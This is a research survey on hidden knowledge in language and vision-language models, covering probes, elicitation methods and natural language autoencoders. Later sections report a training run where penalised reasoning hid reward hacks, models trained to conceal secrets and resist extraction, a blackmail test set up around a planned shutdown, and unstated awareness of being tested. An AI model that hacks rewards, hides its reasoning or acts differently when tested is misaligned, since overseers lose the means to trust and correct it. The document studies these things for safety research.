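A lie detector needs separate evidence of what a model believes, which is hard to get. Questions about images allow a more direct check because the part of the model that processes the picture also works on its own. Most open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A connector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes them with the question and writes an answer. Researchers can therefore compare the information they can read from the encoder with the full model's answers about the same picture.

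In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested four image encoders, both alone and connected to the same language model, Vicuna. The encoders' weights stayed fixed when they were connected, so each full model contained the same encoder that was tested alone. The six tasks, such as judging which of two objects is closer to the camera, depend more on looking at the picture than on background knowledge.

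### Matching a point in two photographs

In the low-level matching task, two photographs show the same scene in different light or from different angles. The first has a dot labelled REF, and the second has four dots labelled A to D, one of which marks the same spot. To answer directly from the encoder, Fu and colleagues took its vector r at REF and its vector a at each option and computed the cosine similarity

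cos(r, a) = (r · a) / (|r| |a|),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They chose the option with the highest value. If A to D scored 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the answer would be B.

This method was right 81.9% of the time with an encoder called DINOv2. The full model, which saw the same labelled dots and had to name a letter, was right 17.0% of the time. The table gives the DINOv2 results for all six tasks, including the full model's accuracy with a blank image.

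| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two photographs | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |
| Which painting has the same style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
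| Which image shows a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% | about 33% |

The drop, averaged over the four encoders, ranged from 15 points for matching parts of similar objects to 45 points for low-level matching. Three models that were widely used at the time showed the same pattern, and their developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

Some scores are below chance because the models favoured certain letters whatever the image showed. To measure this, Fu and colleagues took the absolute difference between how often the model gave each letter and how often that letter was right. They then added up these differences and halved the total. A model that answered A 75% of the time and B 25%, when all four letters were equally often right, would score 0.5. On low-level matching, the figure was 0.49.

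### Where the comparison fails

Fu and colleagues ran three experiments to locate the loss. First, they applied their direct readout to the image vectors after the connector and after each layer of the language model. The information mostly survived, although on some tasks it fell sharply in the last layer. Second, they used 1,000 examples of the task to train up to ten extra vectors to put before the prompt, but this helped only slightly. Third, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model separately. Fine-tuning the language model worked best on most tasks and reduced the letter bias on low-level matching from 0.49 to 0.12.

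They reasonably conclude that the main limit is the language model's ability to use visual information. Their conclusion doesn't establish whether the model found the right answer but failed to state it, or never compared the points.

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) separates these cases in newer models. A probe read the hidden state from which the model chooses its letter, so it had no more information than the model at that point. Zhang also recalibrated the output scores for the four letters to rule out letter bias. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, with some figures calculated from the reported differences.

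| Task | Model's answer | Recalibrated answer | Probe at the answer | Readout given the locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two photographs | 77% | 78% | 80% | 86% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 44% | 46% | 43% | 60% |
| Identical squiggles | 41% | 43% | 64% | 100% |

On parts of similar objects, the image vectors contain information that would improve the answer, but the probe does no better than the model. The model therefore has no unstated right answer, at least none that a linear probe can find, because it never completes the comparison. Zhang traced part of the problem to 32 attention heads that connect the two images. In the first image, 24% of the right option's attention went to the REF point, but so did 20% of the wrong options' attention, partly because it was the only marked point.

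The squiggles are a closer match for hidden knowledge, since the probe beats the recalibrated answer by 21 points. However, removing or amplifying the directions the probe uses changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model doesn't seem to use this signal. For counting, by contrast, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that moderate steering along a probe's direction improved the counts a model gave, while steering along random directions made them worse.

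Other studies find usable evidence inside models that answer wrongly. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) attributes most errors in two models to a failure to use visual evidence, not a failure to encode it. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that in 68% to 91% of errors on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in the picture, the right answer ranked first at some middle layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answers are only yes or no. If a model's errors were all false "no" answers and a middle layer favoured "yes" for every picture, the figure would be 100%. Copying hidden states between runs also had no clear effect at the level of whole layers, so the model may not have used the right answer even when it ranked first at a middle layer.

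### What the readout gets that the model doesn't

The direct readout has several advantages over the full model. It is given the exact locations of the dots, while the model has to find the dots, read their labels and work out what the question asks. The researchers also choose the readout's calculation. For painting styles, Fu and colleagues used a measure of texture from earlier work on style transfer, so much of the method for solving the task was built in. In the squiggle task, the matching shapes were exact copies, and a readout given their locations could match them almost perfectly from the encoder's output, so its 100% score is almost no evidence about the language model.

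Five of the six readouts required no training, but for depth, Fu and colleagues trained an additional network on a separate set of indoor images with measured distances. The 23-point gap on that task so reflects both what the encoder holds and what the additional network learned.

A readout can also succeed without using the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), a probe was 94% accurate on vertical position, but this reflected a prior expectation rather than the image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* recommends repeating the test with the image removed, in addition to the usual probe controls. Zhang ran this test with grey images, and the probe's accuracy fell to at most 31.5%, close to guessing.

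In *Lost in Read-out*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of supervision more closely. They asked five models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families about the quality of photographs, and ranked the photographs by the difference between the logits for "good" and "poor". These rankings correlated with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.80. Linear probes trained on 2,000 rated photographs reached 0.90 to 0.92 in the encoder and 0.84 to 0.91 in the last layer of the language model. A misplaced cut-off between "good" and "poor" can't explain the difference, because it wouldn't change the rankings.

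In the smallest model, the answer's correlation was 0.64. A probe trained on 100 ratings closed 59% of the gap between the answer and the full probe. A probe trained on all 2,000 ratings, but using a randomly initialised copy of the encoder, reached 0.56, so the ratings alone weren't enough. Li and colleagues replaced a single neuron in the language model's last layer with a readout fitted to the same ratings, which raised the answer's correlation to 0.80.

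These controls show that the encoder holds the relevant visual features, but not that the model holds the human judgement. A probe on an encoder trained only to recognise objects reached a correlation of 0.88. The models' answers depended more on colourfulness and less on sharpness than people's ratings did, so "quality" may have had a slightly different meaning in those answers. The probe learned the human meaning from the ratings. On artificially damaged photographs, the probes did no better than the models' answers, and sometimes worse. Editing the neuron also didn't help with yes-or-no questions about quality, which suggests that the edit corrected one way of answering more than it gave access to a general judgement.

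### Newer models and further training

Fu and Zhang both used matching tests from the BLINK benchmark, so older and newer models can be compared. Zhang trained small additions to Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,000 examples of matching parts of similar objects, without changing the encoder.

| Model or method | Same point in two photographs | Same part of two similar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Full models tested by Fu and colleagues | 17–29% | 23–30% |
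| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 attention heads trained | 80% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, all language-model layers trained | 90% | 66% |
| DINOv2 encoder alone | 82% | 54% |

Qwen3-VL-8B uses a different encoder, so the last row is not an upper limit on its scores, and each test has fewer than 200 questions. Even so, newer models have closed much of the gap on low-level matching but little of it on matching parts of similar objects. Light training improved both, which shows that the unchanged encoder already supplied enough information for much better answers.

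It is less certain where the fault lies than that it exists. On Zhang's main test of similar objects, training the 32 chosen heads raised accuracy from 43% to 71%, but training random heads in the same layers raised it to 68%. The all-layer version reached 79%. After that training, 7% of the attention from the wrong options to the first image went to REF, down from 20%.

Training can also close the gap for depth. *DepthLM* fine-tuned vision-language models to estimate distances in ordinary text answers, which made them comparable with specialised vision models without adding a separate network for depth. This comparison is fairer than Fu and colleagues' depth test because both kinds of model are trained for the task.

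### Signals in the first token

In an earlier study, *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggested that a model starts its response with information that it loses while writing. They trained linear probes on the logits for the first token of a response. One task was to detect deceptive questions, such as one about three cats when the picture shows two. LLaVA-7B, an early open model, answered 80% of these questions as if the false premise were true, while the probe missed only 7%. Probes on the second and later tokens did gradually worse, and they suggest that the model "fools itself" as it writes.

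Logits are outputs, so this signal isn't hidden knowledge in the strict sense. They also mainly reflect which word should come next, so a weaker signal at later tokens doesn't show that the model has lost the information, which it could still use by attending to earlier tokens. At the token that ends the response, the logits again worked nearly as well as at the first.

Much of the signal came from the questions. A classifier given only the question's text, encoded by a model called CLIP, was 85% accurate on deceptive questions, compared with 92% for the probe on LLaVA. A classifier given only the picture did no better than chance. Since the task is to notice a conflict between the question and the picture, the text alone should not have helped.

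Image classification gives clearer evidence that information is lost between the encoder and the answer. CLIP, whose encoder LLaVA uses, identified 76.2% of ImageNet pictures without task-specific training, while LLaVA's own answers were right 57.1% of the time. However, CLIP chose from a list of categories, whereas LLaVA had to name the object itself. A probe on the logits for LLaVA's first output token, trained with 16 pictures per category, reached 67.6%. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on the probes' training data. Its answers improved but still did worse than the probes on five of six tasks.

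### Reasoning that moves away from the picture

*The Image Still Has a Say* tracks the probability of the right answer over a longer response. The researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-7B reason about multiple-choice questions, kept the ones it got wrong, and measured the probability of each option at several points in the reasoning. Before the reasoning began, the right option was slightly more likely on average (0.285) than the wrong option the model later chose (0.268). After a quarter of the reasoning, the right option was less likely (0.266) than the wrong one (0.285), and it remained less likely from then on.

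A lead of 0.017 is too small to show that the model knew the answer. As in the work on dropped answers in text reasoning, the researchers also looked only at wrong answers, which leaves out cases where the right option kept its lead.

To test whether the picture still mattered, they replaced it with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and kept the written reasoning the same. At the end of the reasoning, the original picture raised the right option's probability by 0.074 and the wrong option's by 0.015. So the picture still favoured the right answer on average, though not in every case, after the text had moved the model towards another one. In a related test on hidden states, the picture favoured the right option over the chosen one in 61% of errors.

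The researchers then shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the picture while it wrote its final answer. This corrected 7% to 18% of wrong answers, depending on the test, and made 1% to 3% of right answers wrong. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points with the shift, compared with 0.4 points when the model answered again from the same reasoning without it. Some errors therefore come from underusing the picture, but the method leaves most errors uncorrected.

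### Whether the encoder's information is the model's knowledge

The encoder is part of the model, so its vectors are internal states in the ordinary sense. But the photographs also contain everything needed to match two points, just as a logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. The encoder makes the match much easier to compute, although in Fu and colleagues' test the researchers, rather than the model, supplied the comparison and chose the answer.

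It therefore makes more sense to count an answer as the model's knowledge only if the model has computed it, for example when a probe can read it at the point where the language model produces its reply. By that standard, Qwen3-VL-8B has the evidence needed to match parts of similar objects but often doesn't know which parts match. The squiggles are a borderline case, because a probe can read the right answer at that point but the model doesn't appear to use it. This distinction matters for claims that a model knows more than it says, because there can be a large gap between what the encoder holds and what the model answers even if the model never worked out the right answer. It may not matter to someone who only wants better answers, since both kinds of gap show that the encoder isn't the only limit.

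## Explaining why the stated answer falls short

A model that fails to match two images may never have finished comparing them, and a model can also answer a text question before finishing the work. Park and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B school mathematics problems with four options each. The model chose the right option 47.8% of the time, and a probe on its hidden states was right only slightly more often, at 50.3%. When the model could answer in its own words, it got 91.6% right, presumably because it could write out the calculation first. Most of the gap between the two formats therefore comes from work the model hadn't done when it chose an option. Only the probe's 2.5-point lead could reflect answers the model had but didn't state.

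When a probe or another test does find a better answer than the one the model gives, there are several possible causes.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Failed retrieval | The model gives the right answer to another prompt or after thinking | Change the prompt without adding information, or copy in a hidden state from a prompt that works |
| Shifted decision threshold | Output scores rank right answers above wrong ones, but nearly all errors go the same way | Fit a new cut-off on other questions |
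| Stronger competing association | One particular wrong answer keeps coming up, especially if training text often links it to the subject | Remove the phrase that triggers it, or vary how often training text contains the link |
| Later layers overriding earlier ones | The right answer leads in the middle layers, then falls behind | Switch off late layers or attention heads, and compare with random ones |
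| Training that rewards guessing | The model gives a definite answer even when its internal signals show uncertainty | State a penalty for wrong answers and see whether the model declines more often |
| Training that rewards agreement | The model drops right answers mainly when a user disagrees, and more often after post-training | Give the same prompts to versions from before and after post-training |
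| A probe that supplies the knowledge | The probe's lead depends on its labels and disappears on unfamiliar kinds of question | Shuffle the labels, or train the same probe on a network that can't have the knowledge |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same error. For example, a model could lose an answer to an override in its late layers because training rewarded guessing. A competing association could also take effect in those layers.

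### False examples and the late layers

In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt looked for overriding in 11 language models, all now old. They asked each model to classify short texts, for example by sentiment, after showing it up to 40 labelled examples. The labels were all correct in one version and all wrong in a consistent way in another, such as "negative" for every positive text.

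With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower after wrong labels than after right ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the specific wrong label the examples suggested, so it was copying their pattern and not just making random errors. A shifted cut-off between labels can't explain the drop, because the researchers adjusted the cut-off before measuring accuracy.

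They then used the logit lens to read an answer from each layer. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples in the early layers but diverged sharply around layers 13 and 14. The table shows average accuracy on 14 tasks with the whole model and with the late layers switched off.

| Model | Wrong examples, whole model | Wrong examples, late layers off | Right examples, whole model | Right examples, late layers off |
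|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Switching off the late layers improved GPT-J's score by 10 points. The gain for GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, was smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. Halawi and colleagues report that reading the answer from an earlier layer beat the full model's answer in all 11 cases, regardless of model size or instruction tuning, but the size of the benefit varies.

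Much of the effect in GPT-J came from a few attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make those labels more probable. The researchers picked five such heads using a toy task. Removing them closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average across the 14 real tasks, while removing five random heads made little difference. When only half the examples had wrong labels, removing the same heads closed 15% of the gap.

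The late layers may not be making a mistake here. Someone who saw 40 reversed labels might well assume that reversing them was the task and reverse the next one too. But the middle layers seem to draw on what the model already knows about the labels. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", answers read from an earlier layer after wrong examples no longer beat chance.

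The same explanation may not apply to user pressure. When Wang and colleagues put a user's wrong opinion in the prompt, the right answer never gained a strong lead in the middle layers, so the late layers had little to override.

Park and colleagues compared the probe directions that predict the right option with those that predict the model's choice. The average angle between the two sets was 60° to 80° in the middle layers and close to 90° in the later ones, which is about the same as for random directions. Across eight benchmarks, a larger angle went with a larger gap in Llama 3.1 8B (a rank correlation of 0.98). Some of that correlation is built in, because if a model answers nearly every question correctly, the two probes learn from nearly the same labels and should find similar directions.

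### Rewards for guessing and agreement

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than declining earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining.

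Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, so the model should decline.

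This explains why a model doesn't say that it is unsure, but not why it would give a wrong answer when it has a better one available. The usual scoring also rewards the answer most likely to be right. The explanation fits the BBQ stereotype tests, where Llama 3.1 8B rarely chose the option saying that the text doesn't give enough information. It fits the Volvo B58 question poorly, since stating the answer the probe scored highest would have earned the point.

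Human ratings can create similar incentives. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward models for making things up. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), raters also prefer responses that agree with them. Unlike a reward for guessing, a reward for agreement could teach a model to drop a right answer.

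Part of the difference between judging and producing needs no such incentive. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fresh from pretraining has an error rate of at least

2 × (misclassification rate) − (acceptable responses / wrong responses) − δ.

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate true statements from randomly chosen false ones, when half the statements are true. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration and is usually small after pretraining. A birthday question has two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the probabilities misclassify 10% of birthday statements and δ is zero, the model must give wrong answers at least 19.5% of the time (0.20 − 2/364). The model is therefore wrong at least about twice as often when it produces dates as when it classifies them, without concealing anything.

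The model may also not have learned the fact. A related result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### What changes with model size

Some gaps shrink as models get larger. On logic puzzles, the probe's lead over the output scores nearly disappeared. On TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues found that the lead over the model's answers fell from 22 points for Qwen3 4B to 14 points for Qwen3 14B.

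A gap can shrink simply because a better model has less room for improvement. Qwen3 4B got 43.5% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong and Qwen3 14B got 28.4% wrong, but the probe's lead stayed at about half the model's error rate. On the logic puzzles, the gap shrank even after accounting for the room for improvement. The probe closed about two thirds of the distance between the output scores' AUC and a perfect 1 in the smallest model, and about 40% in the 8-billion-parameter model. This decline fits a shifted threshold or a poor conversion of hidden states into output scores, both of which larger models seem to correct.

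Other gaps persist even in leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro store nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested but can't directly recall many of them. Failed retrieval fits this result well, because it depends partly on how the training text presents a fact, and a larger model trained on the same text has the same problem. Competing associations should persist too, since a larger model can learn the misleading link better as well as the correct one. But leading models also differ from small ones in training data and post-training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

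### What post-training changes

Post-training can make a model worse at using facts it already has. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning a model to answer questions from memory and varying the share of training examples that contained facts new to it. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. Kalai and colleagues note that false answers can become rarer at first and more common only later, which is a reason to stop such training early.

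*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two possible mechanisms from later research. A fine-tuned model may in effect learn to guess, responding to unfamiliar questions as it did to the unfamiliar examples in its training. The names it has just learned may also become more probable in unrelated contexts, in which case the fine-tuning itself would have created a competing association. For example, a model that has just learned that someone lives in Porto might start to answer "Porto" to questions about other people.

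Neither mechanism requires the model to lose the old facts. Researchers could test whether the model still encodes the answers to questions it answered correctly before fine-tuning but wrongly afterwards. Davidson and colleagues' experiment suggests that it often would, because further training on unrelated facts damaged their models' ability to produce answers more than their ability to verify them.

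Comparisons between base and chat models don't support the idea that post-training is the main source of these gaps. The smallest model in the logic experiments already favoured YES before post-training. Villuri and colleagues couldn't tell whether post-training had strengthened this preference, because the chat version ranked the conclusions poorly with the base model's prompt (an AUC of 0.60). Halawi and colleagues found the late-layer effect in both base and instruction-tuned models.

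Post-training has a clearer effect on confidence. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning. Pretraining favours this match because, if the probabilities were off, rescaling them would reduce the training loss. Reinforcement learning for good answers doesn't apply the same pressure.

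Poor calibration doesn't necessarily change which answer ranks first, as the temperature correction for Kadavath and colleagues' model suggests. This kind of damage therefore makes a model sound too sure without hiding a right answer, though it could still hide the model's uncertainty from a user who sees only the text.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model discloses about its own behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

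- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The penalty would then have reduced the hacks the model mentioned only from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

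In a comparable run after the developers hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

The result shows that training can make what a model writes diverge from what it does. It doesn't show that the model still recognised the unmentioned shortcuts as shortcuts, since the model may have learned to take them without recognising them. A probe for shortcuts, trained on hidden states from early in the run and tested on those from the end, could help distinguish these cases. The probe would need the usual controls, since it could also learn to detect the kinds of task where shortcuts are likely.

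### The best-supported cause in each setting

The evidence suggests that small models misjudge logic puzzles because their threshold is shifted. Villuri and colleagues corrected most of the errors by changing the threshold. They also tested 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, and found that accuracy fell steadily as the threshold's offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking of the conclusions changed much less.

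When a leading model can complete a rare fact in a familiar passage but can't recall it in answer to a question, the best explanation is failed retrieval. When a prompt mentions something linked to the wrong person, a competing association is the more likely cause, and Tong and colleagues' experiments show that more frequent links in training text can produce such errors. There is good causal evidence for late-layer override only when the prompt contains false examples, and it comes mainly from GPT-J.

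There is a strong theoretical case that incentives to guess lead models to answer when they should decline. Why models agree with users who are wrong is less settled. Post-training made Llama 3.3 70B far less likely to do this than Llama 3.1 70B, which shows that developers can change the behaviour but not what caused it. In tests of misconceptions, stereotypes and photo quality, some of the probe's advantage probably comes from learning what the test counts as correct.

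The 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured on factual questions still has no established cause. A single shifted threshold can't produce it, but failed retrieval and competing associations both could. One test would be to put a related passage that doesn't contain the answer before each question where the probe ranked a never-sampled answer first. If the models then answered correctly, failed retrieval would be the likely cause. If they kept giving the same wrong name, as Gemma did with BMW, a competing association would be more likely.

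## Drawing lessons for eliciting knowledge from stronger models

Nearly all of these experiments use questions whose answers people already know, but reading a model's internal knowledge would matter most where people can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. An AI predicts what a camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake, and its video would look just as good as a video of the real diamond.

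To predict that video correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues ask how developers could train it to report such facts, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge. Extra cameras might not be enough, because a capable system could find plans that fool them all.

### What a trained reporter might learn

The obvious approach is to add a second output, a "reporter", that answers questions using the model's internal computations. Developers would train it on simple scenes, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers questions about complicated scenes honestly.

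Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training, because both are right about the simple scenes it uses. A *direct translator* puts what the model has worked out into human terms. If the model tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a faked video shows a missing diamond in place, the translator answers that it is gone, but the simulator answers that it is there.

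Labelling mistakes would favour the simulator. If people mislabel 2% of the training scenes, a perfect translator matches 98% of the labels and a perfect simulator matches all of them.

This argument shows that the training can fail, but not how likely it is to fail. A linear probe has fewer ways to go wrong than a second network, because it can't compute a person's beliefs and can only read them out if the hidden states already represent them. But language models learn from text that people wrote, and post-training rewards answers that people like, so the models may well represent what people would believe. Levinstein and Herrmann raise a version of this worry when they object that a probe could learn "true and widely believed" instead of "true".

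### The case for optimism

Linear probes can often read knowledge that current models hold but don't state. This gives some hope that a probe trained on questions people can check might also recover what a stronger model knows about questions people can't check.

There is decent evidence that models hold knowledge they don't state, but it mostly isn't the kind that matters in the SmartVault. Where researchers have found a cause, it is usually failed retrieval or a misplaced threshold, not concealment. A model that predicts the faked video is already using the fact that someone tampered with the camera, so that fact should be easier to find in its hidden states than a name the model can't recall and so isn't using. But a helpful passage or more time to think, which can fix failed retrieval, wouldn't make a model report something it had learned to withhold.

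The evidence that probes can read this knowledge comes from questions with known answers, which let researchers compute an AUC for each layer, token and type of probe and pick the best. For questions without known answers, these choices have to carry over from easier questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalised reasonably well from limited supervision and described them as promising for elicitation. But Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between tasks that need different skills, and a question too hard for people to check may well need a skill that the easier ones don't.

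### Probes trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the closest direct test of this transfer in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects the correct sum, 68.

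The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the result as

share of gap recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on right answers in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The best type of probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap, and it recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. The models therefore still represented many right answers while giving Bob's wrong ones. Probes also recovered a larger share of the gap in more capable models, which is encouraging.

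But the method was sensitive to several choices. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, because the two match in Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues reduced this problem by using the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. The best type of probe still recovered only 40% of the gap for science questions, compared with 92% for film, product and other reviews. For Mistral 7B, varying the prompts' wording lowered the average across methods from 63% to 41%.

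The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all questions, even though its ability to train on hard questions without labels should be an advantage.

The setup is also easier than the SmartVault. Fine-tuning required the models to keep computing right answers for Alice, which helped preserve that ability. And because Bob also gets easy questions wrong, training a probe on Alice's answers steers it away from Bob's rule. The same training wouldn't rule out a human simulator, which gets every easy question right. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can distinguish the truth from the model's output, but not from what people believe.

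Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging untrustworthy answers without recovering the right ones. They recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.95. Some of that separation may come from the name itself, because the AUC still reached 0.90 on questions about capitals, where the fine-tuning had barely made Bob's answers less accurate.

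Elicitation methods have done worse on harder tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets are too convenient, because truth is the most prominent feature in them, true and false examples are balanced, and the model can give a definite answer to every question. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties. No method, whether unsupervised or trained on easy questions, did reliably well on any of the three problems, and combining methods helped only partly.

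### Extracting secrets that researchers planted

Other researchers train a model to keep a secret and then try to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word didn't appear in the training data or the prompt. The researchers recovered it both by prompting the model and by reading its hidden states with the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

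Since prompting also worked, the word wasn't strictly hidden. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the hints make the word easy to infer. It adds two other kinds of model, one that follows an encrypted instruction alongside the user's request and one that assumes every user has a particular gender but denies knowing it. Their training included attempts to extract the secret, so that they would learn to resist them.

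These tests are closer to concealment than the experiments on factual questions are, because the models learned to withhold something they use. The tests are still easier than a real audit, because the researchers know the secret and can tell when they have found it. When the secret is a gender, it also has only two likely values. The models rely on the secret in almost every response, which should make it prominent in their hidden states.

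*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese models, which removes the need to plant a secret. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of training a separate decoder.

### Translating hidden states into text

Probes and most tests of secrets require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method from Anthropic that produces open-ended descriptions instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modules, both made from copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives one hidden state in place of a token and writes a few short passages about it. The *activation reconstructor*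 receives only that text and tries to reproduce the hidden state.

Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The researchers measure this as

variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h is the hidden state, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The versions they studied scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text left out a fair amount.

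This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text, so the researchers added an initial step that trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The two modules could also have developed a private code, but there is little sign of one, since paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly.

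Reconstruction is attractive for elicitation mainly because it requires no human labels, so the method has no labeling errors to copy. But the verbalizer is itself a language model and can write something plausible that the hidden state doesn't contain.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but a description of its hidden states included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

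To measure this more widely, they generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as showing awareness, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations (4%) also counted, and both were about designing evaluations.

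The 5% line is weak evidence by itself. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The stronger evidence is that the measure moved as expected when the researchers changed the conditions. It rose when they steered the model towards representations of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several differences were within the noise.

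Even so, the researchers don't treat the percentages as measures of how strongly the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the method found less awareness than the model's own text showed, and even its descriptions of tokens next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention the suspicion. A follow-up question might have revealed the awareness, so it may not be hidden knowledge in the strict sense.

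### An audit, and what the descriptions can get wrong

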